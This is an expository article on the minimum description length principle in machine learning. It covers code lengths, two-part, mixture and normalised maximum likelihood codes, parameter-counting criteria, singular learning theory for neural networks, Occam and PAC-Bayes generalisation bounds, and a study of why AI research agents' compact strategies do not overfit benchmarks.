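# Minimum description length as an alternative to minimising error in machine learning, and its practical limits

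## Learning as finding the shortest description

Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle from statistics and information theory for choosing between models of data. Roos summarises it in *Minimum Description Length Principle*as saying that one should prefer the model that allows the shortest description of the data, counting the model's complexity as part of the description. A model here is anything that assigns probabilities to data, such as a coin with a fixed bias, a curve with some noise around it, or a neural network that turns a photograph into probabilities for ten kinds of object.

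Most machine learning follows a simpler rule, in which a training algorithm adjusts a network's numerical parameters, called weights, until its predictions fit a set of examples as closely as possible. A number called the loss measures the remaining misfit. The usual loss is itself a description length, but it omits the length of the network's own description, which MDL adds. Whether this addition makes a better training objective depends on three things that people often confuse: whether the shortest description belongs to a model that predicts well, whether an optimiser can find that model, and whether anyone can compute the length at all.

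### Probabilities as code lengths

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald starts with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 over and over, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four 0s for every 1. It looks irregular, but a suitable code shortens it by a fixed fraction. On this view, regularity is whatever makes a shorter description possible, and learning means finding that regularity.

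A code gives every possible message its own string of bits, called a codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so messages can follow one another without gaps and still be decoded unambiguously. The code a = 0, b = 10, c = 11 is a prefix code. If c were 01 instead, the bits 010 could mean a then b, or c then a. Prefix codes obey Kraft's inequality, which means that the sum of 2^(−L) over all codewords, where L is a codeword's length in bits, is at most 1. For the three codewords above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so shortening one codeword requires lengthening another.

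Probabilities satisfy the same constraint, since they sum to 1. So every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which an outcome of probability p has length −log2 p bits, and every prefix code corresponds to a distribution. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three, and a certain outcome takes none. These lengths can be fractional, but a sender can encode a long sequence as a single message, so rounding adds at most one bit in total. MDL uses only the lengths of the codewords, so the ones in the code never have to be constructed.

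The budget also explains why a sequence of coin tosses can rarely be compressed much. There are few short descriptions, so under any one code, fewer than one in a million strings of a given length shrink by more than 20 bits. This limit holds only if sender and receiver fix the code before the data arrive. Otherwise, they could assign the one-bit codeword 1 to whatever string turned up. This condition matters because fitting a model to data amounts to designing a code after seeing them.

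### What the training loss counts

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, set the problem up with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same images. Only Alice has the labels that go with them, and she wants to send these in as few bits as possible. Suppose that both already hold the same model, which gives a probability p(y|x) to each label y for an image x. Then Alice's message for n images costs

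−log2 p(y1|x1) − log2 p(y2|x2) − … − log2 p(yn|xn) bits.

This sum is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers and language models. Software usually reports it as an average per example in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts that average to bits. If the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, that label adds 0.15 bits to the sum. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 3.3 bits, and at 0.001 almost 10. Squared error, the usual loss for fitting curves, also corresponds to a code length. If the noise around the curve follows a normal distribution of fixed width, the code length is the summed squared error multiplied by a constant, plus a second constant.

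A code built for the wrong distribution wastes bits. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average waste per outcome when the data come from a distribution P and the code from a distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) · log2( P(x) / Q(x) ).

In Grünwald's third string, a fifth of the digits are 1s, so the matching code uses log2 5, or 2.32 bits, for a 1 and 0.32 bits for a 0. The average is 0.72 bits a digit. The fair-coin code uses one bit for every digit. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.28 bits a digit, or about 2,800 extra bits over the whole string. The divergence changes if the roles are swapped. Fair-coin tosses take an average of 1.32 bits each under the string's matching code, 0.32 more than under the fair-coin code. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

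The average cross-entropy on fresh data is the entropy of the source, which measures its unpredictability, plus the KL divergence from the source to the model. The model can't change the source's entropy, so it can lower the cross-entropy only by moving closer to the source. This argument doesn't hold for training data, because the model has already been fitted to them.

### Why a perfect fit can be worthless

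Alice and Bob had to share the model in advance. They cannot do this with a trained model, because Alice trained it on the labels that Bob lacks.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, each with one of ten labels. Without a model, each label takes log2 10, or about 3.32, bits to send, so the full set takes about 199,000 bits. Suppose Alice's model is a lookup table of the correct label for each image. It makes no errors and its cross-entropy is zero, so no model can beat it on training loss. But Alice must also send Bob the table, which takes the same 199,000 bits. She has moved the labels from one part of the message to the other without compressing them, and the table cannot label new images.

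Real networks can behave much like the table. Blier and Ollivier cite a 2017 finding by Zhang and colleagues that convolutional networks commonly used to classify images can reach 100% training accuracy on randomly assigned labels. Such labels bear no relation to the images, so by the counting argument above, no code agreed in advance can be expected to shorten them. Any bits removed from the loss must be added to the description of the weights. The total description length can therefore distinguish this network from one that has learned to recognise digits, which training accuracy alone cannot do.

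Statisticians knew about overfitting from fitting polynomials, long before neural networks. A polynomial of degree at most n − 1 can pass through any n points with distinct horizontal positions. It fits the random scatter as closely as the underlying trend, so it typically does very badly on a second sample from the same source. The common remedy is to hold some data back and test the model on them. MDL instead includes the bits needed to describe the coefficients in the total it minimises.

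### The MDL objective

In its simplest version, which Grünwald calls crude, MDL picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D|H) is the number of bits that describe the data D with the model's help. A description in this form is a two-part code. For a classifier the second term is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the training set. The whole difference between MDL and loss minimisation is therefore L(H). If every candidate model cost the same number of bits to describe, the two would make the same choice.

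Suppose 10,000 coin tosses give 5,050 heads. Encoding them under the fair-coin model takes 10,000 bits, and the model needs no further description. Setting the bias to the observed 0.505 lowers the loss by about 0.7 bits, but Bob must then be told the bias. The simplest way is to send him the number of heads, which is between 0 and 10,000 and so takes log2 10,001, or about 13.3 bits. Loss minimisation therefore selects the fitted bias, while MDL keeps the fair coin. With 2,000 heads, the fitted bias would have lowered the loss by about 2,780 bits, far more than the 13.3 needed to describe it, and both methods would have selected it.

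Alice could state the bias less precisely and use fewer than 13.3 bits. Choosing such code lengths without being arbitrary is the hard part of MDL, and its theorists had no fully precise method until 1996, even for many ordinary statistical models.

L(D|H) grows with every new example, while L(H), the length of the model's description, is fixed for a given model. Per example, the MDL objective is the average loss plus L(H)/n, which shrinks as n grows. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, observe that when there are few parameters relative to the data, the MDL estimate is usually almost indistinguishable from the maximum-likelihood estimate, which minimises the loss alone. L(H) has the most influence when the model is large relative to its data, as with an image classifier that has millions of weights and is trained on 50,000 labels.

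### Regularisation and the most probable model

Practitioners already add terms to the loss. Regularisation is the general name for any addition that discourages overfitting, and a common one penalises the sum of the squared weights. The link to MDL runs through Bayes' rule. Give each model a prior probability P(H), its probability before any data. After the data, its probability is proportional to P(D|H) · P(H). Taking −log2 turns the product into a sum,

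−log2 P(D|H) − log2 P(H),

and both terms are code lengths. The most probable model is therefore the one with the shortest two-part description, under a code that charges −log2 P(H) bits for H. The penalty on squared weights corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Grünwald and Roos define MDL estimators in general as maximum likelihood with a penalty, and these coincide with the most probable parameter setting whenever the penalty comes from a proper prior.

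MDL has nearly the same form as regularisation, but the two differ in how the penalty is set. In regularisation, an engineer multiplies a weight penalty by a coefficient and tunes that coefficient on held-out data. In a two-part code, both terms are already in bits, so there is no coefficient to tune, and L(H) has to be a length that satisfies Kraft's inequality. L(H) must also account for the precision to which Alice states each weight, which a penalty on squared weights does not.

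The difference from Bayesian statistics is more a matter of interpretation. For a strict Bayesian, a prior over models expresses degrees of belief that one of them is true. Grünwald objects that people routinely use models they know to be false, such as hidden Markov models of speech, and that a prior over such models expresses certainty about a falsehood. In MDL, the prior is only a device for obtaining short codes and doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs. MDL also allows codes that aren't based on a prior, and Grünwald and Roos argue that this ultimately makes it quite different from Bayesian statistics.

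### The shortest description of all

So far the code has come from a restricted family, such as coin biases or polynomials. Without any restriction, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string and then halts is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The repeated 0001 and the first million digits of π both have low complexity, although counting digit frequencies would not help compress the digits of π. A long run of coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to its own length.

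The definition depends on the programming language, but only within limits. According to the invariance theorem, the lengths of the shortest programs in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, whatever the string. A program in language A can run in language B if it is preceded by an interpreter for A written in B, so the constant is no more than the length of the interpreter. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for a small data set it can exceed everything else in the sum, and the choice of hypothesis may then depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

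A worse obstacle is that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a second program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some threshold, such as a billion bits. This program would be only a few lines longer than the algorithm, so the threshold could be set well above the program's length. The program would then print a string that, by definition, no program so short can print, so the algorithm cannot exist.

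Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on the string's Kolmogorov complexity, but no general method can prove that no shorter program exists. Practical MDL therefore uses restricted families of codes for which researchers can calculate the shortest description, even though these codes miss some regularities. For example, a code based only on coin biases cannot exploit the fact that a string consists of the binary digits of π. The description length that researchers report for a data set or a network depends on the code they chose, and a better code might lower it.

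### Origins

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at this idea. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) sought a general method for predicting how a long sequence of symbols continues. One of the paper's proposals assigns prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, produce them. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, trace the basic ideas to a report of November 1960. Kolmogorov reached similar conclusions independently in 1963–64 while studying information and randomness. Solomonoff's papers apparently drew little attention until Kolmogorov began citing them in 1968.

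*An information measure for classification* (Wallace and Boulton, 1968) addresses the problem of sorting things into classes by their measurements. It proposes that the best classification is the one that gives the shortest record of all the measurements. The record must include a description of the classes, because the receiver does not know them beforehand. Without that description, Wallace and Boulton noted, the message gets steadily shorter as the number of classes rises, so fit alone cannot determine how many classes there are. They also recognised that the shortest total message corresponds to the most probable hypothesis under a prior. In its first tests, their program, SNOB, produced classifications that agreed well with conventional taxonomy. The approach, which became known as minimum message length, is explicitly Bayesian and minimises the expected message length under a subjective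 prior, whereas MDL uses codes designed for the worst case.

The name MDL dates from Rissanen's 1978 paper on time series, *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*. The number of digits needed to write down an observed series depends on the assumed model, and minimising that number determines both how many parameters the model should have and their values. Gács and Vitányi report that Rissanen described the invention as based on Solomonoff's work, but Grünwald writes that Rissanen did not know that work at the time and took inspiration from Kolmogorov's 1965 paper and Hirotugu Akaike's 1973 model-selection criterion. Rissanen avoided the incomputability of the shortest program by allowing only probability models as descriptions, instead of arbitrary programs.

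## How to put a price on a model: two-part, Bayesian and normalised maximum likelihood codes

After restricting the candidates to one family of probability models, such as coins with a fixed bias, we still have to decide how many bits to count for specifying one member. Suppose Alice tosses a coin 1,000 times and wants to send Bob the results. The fair-coin code takes 1,000 bits whatever the results. If 700 tosses come up heads, the code for a bias of 0.7 takes 881 bits, and if 520 do, the code for a bias of 0.52 takes 999. The fitted bias always gives a shorter code than the fair coin unless there are exactly 500 heads, so maximum likelihood picks it. MDL also counts the bits needed to tell Bob the bias.

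### How precisely to state a parameter

Sending the exact number of heads would take log2 1,001, or about 10, bits, but Alice doesn't need that much precision. If she rounds the bias, Bob decodes with a slightly wrong code, and the waste is the KL divergence from the fitted coin to the rounded one, multiplied by the number of tosses. For a fitted bias θ and a small rounding error e, it comes to about

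n · e² / (2 ln 2 · θ(1 − θ)) bits.

The extra code length grows with the square of the error because the fitted bias minimises a smooth code-length curve, where the slope is zero. With 700 heads, an error of 0.005 adds less than a tenth of a bit, while an error of 0.05 adds 8.6 bits.

Now let Alice and Bob agree on a list of evenly spaced biases with a gap d between neighbours. Naming one takes log2(1/d) bits, and the squared rounding error averages d²/12. For 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, this gives roughly:

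| Gap between biases | Bits to name one | Average waste on the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 13.8 |

Halving the gap always takes one more bit and cuts the waste to a quarter. The best gap is √(12θ(1 − θ)/n), which is 0.05 here and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The standard deviation of the share of heads shrinks at the same rate. It is about 0.014 in this example, so the third decimal of Alice's estimate mostly reflects chance.

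At the best gap, the average waste is 0.72 bits for any n, while the number of biases on the list grows like √n. Stating the parameter therefore takes (1/2) log2 n bits plus a constant. For 1,000 tosses, (1/2) log2 n is 5.0, which happens to match the lowest total in the table. With 700 heads, the code length is about 881 + 5 = 886 bits for the fitted coin and 1,000 for the fair coin, so MDL selects the fitted coin. With 520 heads, the fitted coin takes 999 + 5 = 1,004 bits, so MDL keeps the fair coin. MDL switches to the fitted coin at 542 heads. If Alice stated the bias exactly, the switch would come only at 559.

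### The cost of k parameters

The same argument applies to each parameter of a larger model. Grünwald gives the total as

−log2 P(D|θ̂) + (k/2) log2 n + a constant that depends on k,

where θ̂ stands for the best-fitting values of all k parameters. Suppose that each toss may depend on the m tosses before it. This model, a Markov chain of order m, has a separate bias for each of the 2^m possible recent histories. At 5 bits per bias, a chain of order 3 costs 40 bits. A chain of order 10 costs about 5,100, five times as much as sending the 1,000 tosses without any model.

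Schwarz derived the first two terms from a Bayesian argument in 1978, and statisticians know them as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). They usually multiply the formula by two and use natural logarithms, which doesn't affect the choice of model. BIC omits the constant, so it gives the same penalty to any two models with the same number of parameters.

Akaike's criterion (AIC), one of Rissanen's inspirations, instead adds a flat penalty of 1.44 bits per parameter, whatever the sample size. With 530 heads the fitted coin saves 2.6 bits, so AIC selects it but BIC does not. Grünwald and Roos explain that when there are finitely many models to compare, BIC eventually settles on the smallest one that contains the true distribution, while AIC keeps some chance of choosing too large a model. They add that predictions from the model AIC selects approach the best possible ones faster, by a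 factor of order log n. Yang proved in 2005 that no method can have both advantages in full. The standard MDL codes behave like BIC.

The weak point of the two-part code is the list of biases. Kraft's inequality allows any list that Alice and Bob fix in advance, including one that gives the bias 0.52 a one-bit codeword and the rest longer ones. Under that code, 520 heads take 998.8 + 1 = 999.8 bits, and MDL rejects the fair coin after all. Grünwald notes that two-part MDL with any fixed code will eventually find the true distribution for a wide variety of model families. But the number of observations it needs depends on the code, so this result is of little help at practical sample sizes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the lack of a rule for designing the model's code a main problem of the crude method.

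### Averaging over parameters

Two-part codes also waste bits. Suppose Alice uses her 10 bits to send the exact number of heads, 700. Bob now knows that the sequence has 700 heads, but the code for a bias of 0.7 still reserves codewords for sequences with 699 or 701. Alice could instead number only the sequences with exactly 700 heads and send the index of hers, which takes 876.1 bits and reduces her total from 891.3 to 886.1 bits.

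This shorter code is a Bayesian mixture code. Such a code doesn't single out one bias. It averages the probabilities that all the biases give to the data, weighted by a prior w:

P_Bayes(D) = ∫ P(D|θ) w(θ) dθ,

and the data cost −log2 P_Bayes(D) bits. For a coin with a uniform prior, the integral is 1 divided by 1,001 times the number of sequences with the observed count of heads, which reproduces Alice's total exactly. If the parameters come from a discrete list, it is easy to see why averaging helps. A two-part code uses only the largest term P(D|θ)w(θ), and a sum of such terms is at least as large as any one of them. The mixture therefore never does worse than the two-part code with the same prior.

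In this scheme, Alice and Bob share a single distribution that represents the whole family, so Alice doesn't send Bob a bias. The resulting code is called universal if it compresses any data nearly as well as the best member of the family, chosen after seeing the data. Its regret is the number of extra bits it uses compared with that best member. This regret takes the place of the bits that a two-part code uses to describe the model.

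With the uniform prior, the regret is 4.8 bits for 700 heads and 4.7 for 500, but 10 if every toss comes up heads. How the regret varies with the number of heads depends on the prior, which someone has to choose. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) for a coin and so puts more weight on extreme biases, gives a regret of about 5.3 bits for most counts and 5.8 when all tosses land the same way.

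### Normalised maximum likelihood

One way to remove the choice is to use the code that minimises the largest regret over all possible data. Shtarkov found this minimax code in 1987, and Rissanen made it the basis of modern MDL in 1996.

Ideally, each dataset would get the probability that its own best-fitting model gives it, so that the regret would always be zero. These numbers add up to too much. For two tosses, the best fit to two heads is a coin that always lands heads, which gives that result a probability of 1. Two tails likewise get 1. Each mixed sequence is best fitted by a fair coin and gets 1/4. The sum is 2.5, and no code can correspond to probabilities that sum to more than 1. Shtarkov's solution is to divide by the sum:

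P_NML(D) = P(D|θ̂(D)) / Σ P(D′|θ̂(D′)),

where D′ runs over every dataset of the same size and θ̂(D′) is the best fit to that dataset. This is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. The four sequences now have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Each costs log2 2.5, or 1.32, bits more than under its own best-fitting coin.

Because the regret is the same for every dataset, no other code can have a smaller maximum. Any different distribution must give at least one dataset a lower probability than NML does, since both sum to 1, and on that dataset its regret is larger. The constant regret, log2 of the sum, is the parametric complexity of the family. It measures how many different datasets the family can fit well. The total code length is

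−log2 P(D|θ̂(D)) + parametric complexity,

which is the training loss of the best fit plus a price that belongs to the family as a whole.

For 1,000 tosses the sum is about 40.3, and its logarithm is 5.3 bits. Grünwald interprets the sum as roughly the number of distinguishable models in the family. In that sense, 1,000 tosses can tell about forty coins apart. The approximation (1/2) log2(nπ/2) also gives 5.3 here, although for two tosses it gives 0.83 instead of 1.32. The codes compare as follows, in bits:

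| Code | 700 heads | 520 heads | 1,000 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Best fit, bias not paid for | 881.3 | 998.8 | 0 |
| Two-part, exact count | 891.3 | 1,008.8 | 10.0 |
| Mixture, uniform prior | 886.1 | 1,003.5 | 10.0 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 886.6 | 1,004.2 | 5.3 |

The NML code is slightly longer than the mixture code on the first two datasets and much shorter on the third, as expected of a code designed for the worst case. With NML, the fair coin gives the shorter code until there are 543 heads, one more than with the rough penalty of (1/2) log2 n.

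For well-behaved families with k parameters, Rissanen's 1996 expansion gives the parametric complexity as

(k/2) log2(n/2π) + log2 ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ,

plus a remainder that vanishes as n grows. I(θ) is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sharply the model's predictions change when its parameters move, and |I(θ)| is its determinant. For a coin, the integral equals π, which yields the approximation above. The first term is the familiar count of parameters. The second doesn't grow with n, and BIC leaves it out.

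That second term can matter in small samples. Grünwald recounts a comparison of two laws from psychophysics that relate a stimulus such as light intensity to perceived brightness. Stevens' law is y = ax^b and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), so each has two parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the trials. It can fit more patterns and has the higher parametric complexity, so when the two laws fit equally well, MDL favours Fechner's, whereas BIC scores them equally because they have the same number of parameters.

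*Theory as data compression* (2026) argues that NML is also central because its complexity term depends only on the set of distributions in the model. Describing a coin by its odds instead of its probability doesn't change it, whereas an even grid of odds and an even grid of probabilities give different two-part codes. The practical gain over the older codes can still be small. For exponential families, which include the coin and many other textbook models, the mixture with Jeffreys' prior becomes indistinguishable from NML as the sample grows. An optimally designed two-part code also comes close when there are many parameters, but Grünwald complains that people often use much cruder ones.

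NML does not remove the need for two-part codes either. If every model on an infinite list contains just one distribution, each has a parametric complexity of zero, and choosing the shortest NML code is the same as maximising likelihood. Alice must therefore also state which model she is using. A simple code for whole numbers does this in 2 log2 j + 1 bits for the model numbered j. Grünwald and Roos treat the choice of input variables for a regression in the same way, with Alice stating how many of the candidates she uses and then which ones. If she uses 10 out of 1,000, this takes about 88 bits, before she describes any coefficients.

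### Families with infinite complexity

For some of the simplest families, the sum in the NML formula is infinite. Take n measurements with normally distributed noise of known width σ and an unknown mean. The data are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral. If the average of the measurements lies within a range of length R, the complexity is

log2( R√n / (σ√(2π)) ).

With 1,000 measurements and σ = 1, the complexity is 10.3 bits if the mean is limited to a range of 100, and 23.6 bits if the range is a million. Every doubling of the range adds one bit, so with no limit on the mean the complexity is infinite and the NML code does not exist. Jeffreys' prior fails too, because it would have to spread a total probability of 1 evenly over an infinite line. According to Grünwald and Roos, the plain NML integral is ill-defined for almost every parametric model whose outcomes are unbounded.

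There are several ways to fix this. Alice can first send a rough bound on the mean and then use the NML code for that range. If she states only the order of magnitude of the bound, the extra code length grows extremely slowly with the size of the mean. A more general fix is to multiply the likelihood by a luckiness function v(θ) before maximising and normalising. Like a prior, v favours some parameter values, but it need not sum to 1. It is called a luckiness function because the code is short if the data happen to fall where v is large. As a default, Grünwald and Roos recommend setting aside the first few observations and using them to determine v.

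These repairs bring back a little of the arbitrariness that NML was meant to remove. Rissanen proposed normalising a second time, over the bounds, but then moving the zero point of the measuring scale changes the code length of the same data. The preference for some regions is usually slight when there are a few parameters and plenty of data, but it may not be for a network with more weights than training examples.

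### Summing over every possible dataset

The coin's sum has 2^1,000 terms, but sequences with the same number of heads contribute equally, so 1,001 terms suffice. For outcomes with several categories, Kontkanen and Myllymäki found a linear-time algorithm in 2007. Such shortcuts depend on a formula for the best fit, which neural networks lack. For a classifier trained on MNIST's 60,000 images, the sum would have 10^60,000 terms, one for each way of labelling the images, and each term would require training a separate network to the best possible fit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes the code as intractable for most practical models, including deep networks.

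Plain NML would fail for large networks even with unlimited computing power, because they can fit random labels. If a family can fit every labelling with a probability arbitrarily close to 1, every term in the sum is 1 and the sum is 10^60,000. The parametric complexity is then about 199,000 bits, which is as many as it takes to encode the labels without a model. The true labels would compress no better than random ones. NML treats all members of a family alike, so a family that can fit any labelling gives no compression unless we favour some members over others.

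Gradient descent may not find the best fit in the family. For models whose best fit is hard to compute, Grünwald replaces θ̂(D′) in the sum with the estimate that the training algorithm returns. The resulting complexity is smaller, because the algorithm can't fit as many patterns as the family could. But computing it still requires a training run for every possible dataset, and the reduction is slight if the algorithm fits random labels almost perfectly.

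NML also requires the sample size in advance. Two heads have a probability of 0.4 under the code for two tosses, but under the code for three, the sequences that begin with two heads have a combined probability of 0.397. Bob therefore can't use one NML distribution to predict a stream of data whose length he doesn't know. The mixture code with a fixed prior avoids this problem, but for a network it requires an integral over millions of weights.

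### Why counting parameters fails for networks

The formula (k/2) log2 n needs neither a sum nor an integral, but it is a poor fallback for large networks. For a network with a million weights and 60,000 training labels, it gives 7.9 million bits, forty times as many as are needed to send the labels without a model. The formula would therefore rule out any such network, whatever it had learned.

The formula does not apply here, for two reasons. First, Foster and Stine showed that the expansion behind it generally holds only when k is much smaller than n. Second, it assumes a regular model, in which different parameter values always give different predictions and every small change of parameters has a measurable effect. Networks violate this assumption in many ways. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, and if a unit's outgoing weights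 are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Alice would waste bits by telling Bob which of many equivalent settings she chose.

A coin model with one redundant weight shows the effect. Let the probability of heads be 1/2 + ab, where a and b are adjustable weights. Counting both parameters gives a code length of log2 1,000, or about 10 bits, for the model when there are 1,000 tosses. But the coin's bias depends only on the product ab, so every pair with ab = 0.2 gives the same bias of 0.7. Alice needs to specify only the curve of equivalent pairs, to a precision of about 1/√n, which takes 5 bits, as before.

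Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this kind of redundancy in general. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use it to construct a two-part code for models with redundant parameters. Their code divides the distributions that a network can represent into groups that n observations can barely tell apart. It then charges each group −log of the share of weight space that produces it, so predictions that many settings of the weights share are cheap to describe. If the data come from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, the code exceeds the ideal one by

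λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows.

The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the region of nearly equivalent weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In a regular model with k parameters, the region is an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to 1/√n. Its volume is proportional to n^(−k/2), so λ is k/2, which gives the old formula again. For the pair ab = 0.2, the region is a strip that narrows in only one direction, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, is usually a minor correction. It is 1 for that strip and 2 for a fair coin, where either weight can be zero and the region is cross-shaped.

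In a regular model the leading term does not depend on the data, but in a singular one λ depends on the distribution that generated them, so the same network can add few bits to the code length for one task and many for another. This fits the observation that one architecture can both learn digits and memorise random labels. Grünwald and Roos report a Bayesian counterpart, Watanabe's criterion, which replaces BIC's k/2 with λ and agrees with BIC when the model is regular.

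Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints saved throughout training. They estimated a local version of λ by randomly perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means many directions in weight space hardly affect the loss. Separately, they rounded all the weights to a limited set of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest set that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more values. The relation was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98 in the main models shown.

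The match supports the link between redundancy and compressibility, but the R² makes it look closer than it is. The theory predicts a straight line in the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the line was fitted to the number of values itself. The fit also leaves out some checkpoints. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and Urdshals and colleagues name as main limitations that their estimates probably differ from the true values and are sensitive to the settings of the sampling procedure.

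A good estimate of λ does not give Alice a code she could use either. The theorem describes growth as n increases and leaves an unspecified constant, which could be very large for a model with billions of weights. Its code also requires the volumes of regions in weight space that no one can map. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that any practical two-part code for a network has to round the weights to some precision, and that the choice of precision affects the balance between model and data. They instead use the prequential code, which never sends the weights.

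## When a short description predicts well, and when it does not

A code length measures how well a model compresses the training data, but people usually train a classifier to label new data. A short counting argument links compression to accuracy on new data.

### The Occam bound

Suppose we pick one classifier before looking at any data. Its training error is the share of n examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. If the examples are independent, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. For 60,000 examples and a margin of one percentage point, this bound is about six in a million.

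Training, however, picks the classifier after seeing the data, and among enough classifiers some will fit by luck. The remedy is to ration the risk. Let Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prefix code for classifiers, and allow a classifier with an L-bit description a failure probability of only δ · 2^(−L). By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

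true error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Because the bound covers all classifiers at once, the training algorithm may choose among them in any way. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a classifier with a 1,000-bit description has a margin of 7.6 percentage points. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the margin is 1,360 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. The margin reaches 100 points at about 173,000 bits, which is less than a fifth of a bit per weight for this network. A classifier that makes no training errors gets a better bound, without the square root and the factor of 2. If the 1,000-bit classifier made no training errors, this would bound its error rate at 1.2%.

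Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves that a sharper form of this bound can't be improved much without extra information about the problem, because for any set of code lengths some learning problem comes close to violating it. The bound can also be useful in practice. Langford describes decision trees by listing the choices the learning algorithm made while building them, such as "second choice, third choice". The resulting error bounds were below 100% on all the standard datasets tested, and on some of the smaller ones they were tighter than the bound obtained by holding out a fifth of the data for testing.

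### Bounds for imprecise weights and for labels

Many of those 32 million bits describe digits that hardly affect the predictions. The PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") exploits this by replacing the single classifier with a distribution Q over classifiers. A new classifier drawn at random from Q makes each prediction. In a simplified form of the bound, KL(Q‖P) replaces L ln 2, where P is a prior fixed in advance and the divergence uses natural logarithms. The other term grows slightly, to ln((n + 1)/δ).

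Langford applies this to linear classifiers, which check whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive. The prior is a standard bell curve for each weight, and Q is the same distribution shifted a distance μ in the direction of the trained weights. The divergence is then μ²/2, however many weights there are. A shift of 10 gives a divergence of 50 nats, or 72 bits, and a margin of about 2.3 percentage points for 60,000 examples. But a small shift is enough only if the examples lie far from the decision boundary, so that randomly perturbed weights still label them correctly. The guarantee also applies only to the randomised classifier, which may behave differently from the trained one.

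*PAC-MDL Bounds* (Blum and Langford, 2003) relates these bounds and several others to the number of bits needed to send the labels in a game much like Alice and Bob's. Langford's overview page, *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, adds that any language for describing transductive classifiers, which label a fixed collection of inputs, yields a bound. The message therefore doesn't have to list any weights. Yang and colleagues object that this result leaves open how to measure a network's description length, and they propose using the regret of the prequential code.

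### Why research agents don't overfit their benchmarks

In some cases the relevant description is short. Studies with fresh test sets have found that most improvements on machine learning benchmarks carry over to new data. This happens even though researchers reuse the same benchmarks for years and adjust each model after seeing the last one's score, which should in principle gradually fit the models to the quirks of the test data. *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?* (Roth, 2026), an Amazon Science article published in September, suggests that AI agents doing such research avoid this because their strategies fit into a few tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

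In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), an "explorer" agent based on Claude Opus repeatedly edits a training script, trains a model and receives its score on a validation set. A second agent reads the record of this search and condenses the strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A fresh "reproducer" then gets only that prompt and the training data, without the validation data or the explorer's code, so anything the explorer learned from the validation set has to pass through the prompt.

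Across eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and reward modelling, the explorers reached 41 successive best scores. Reproducers with 32-token prompts matched the explorer's result to within 5%, or beat it, in 38 of the 41 cases. With an empty prompt, they matched only the explorer's first attempt. One explorer built a small language model with about 30 non-default choices. Compressing its strategy to 16 tokens did not reduce performance, but performance collapsed at 8 tokens, when the prompt no longer included the batch size and two details of the architecture.

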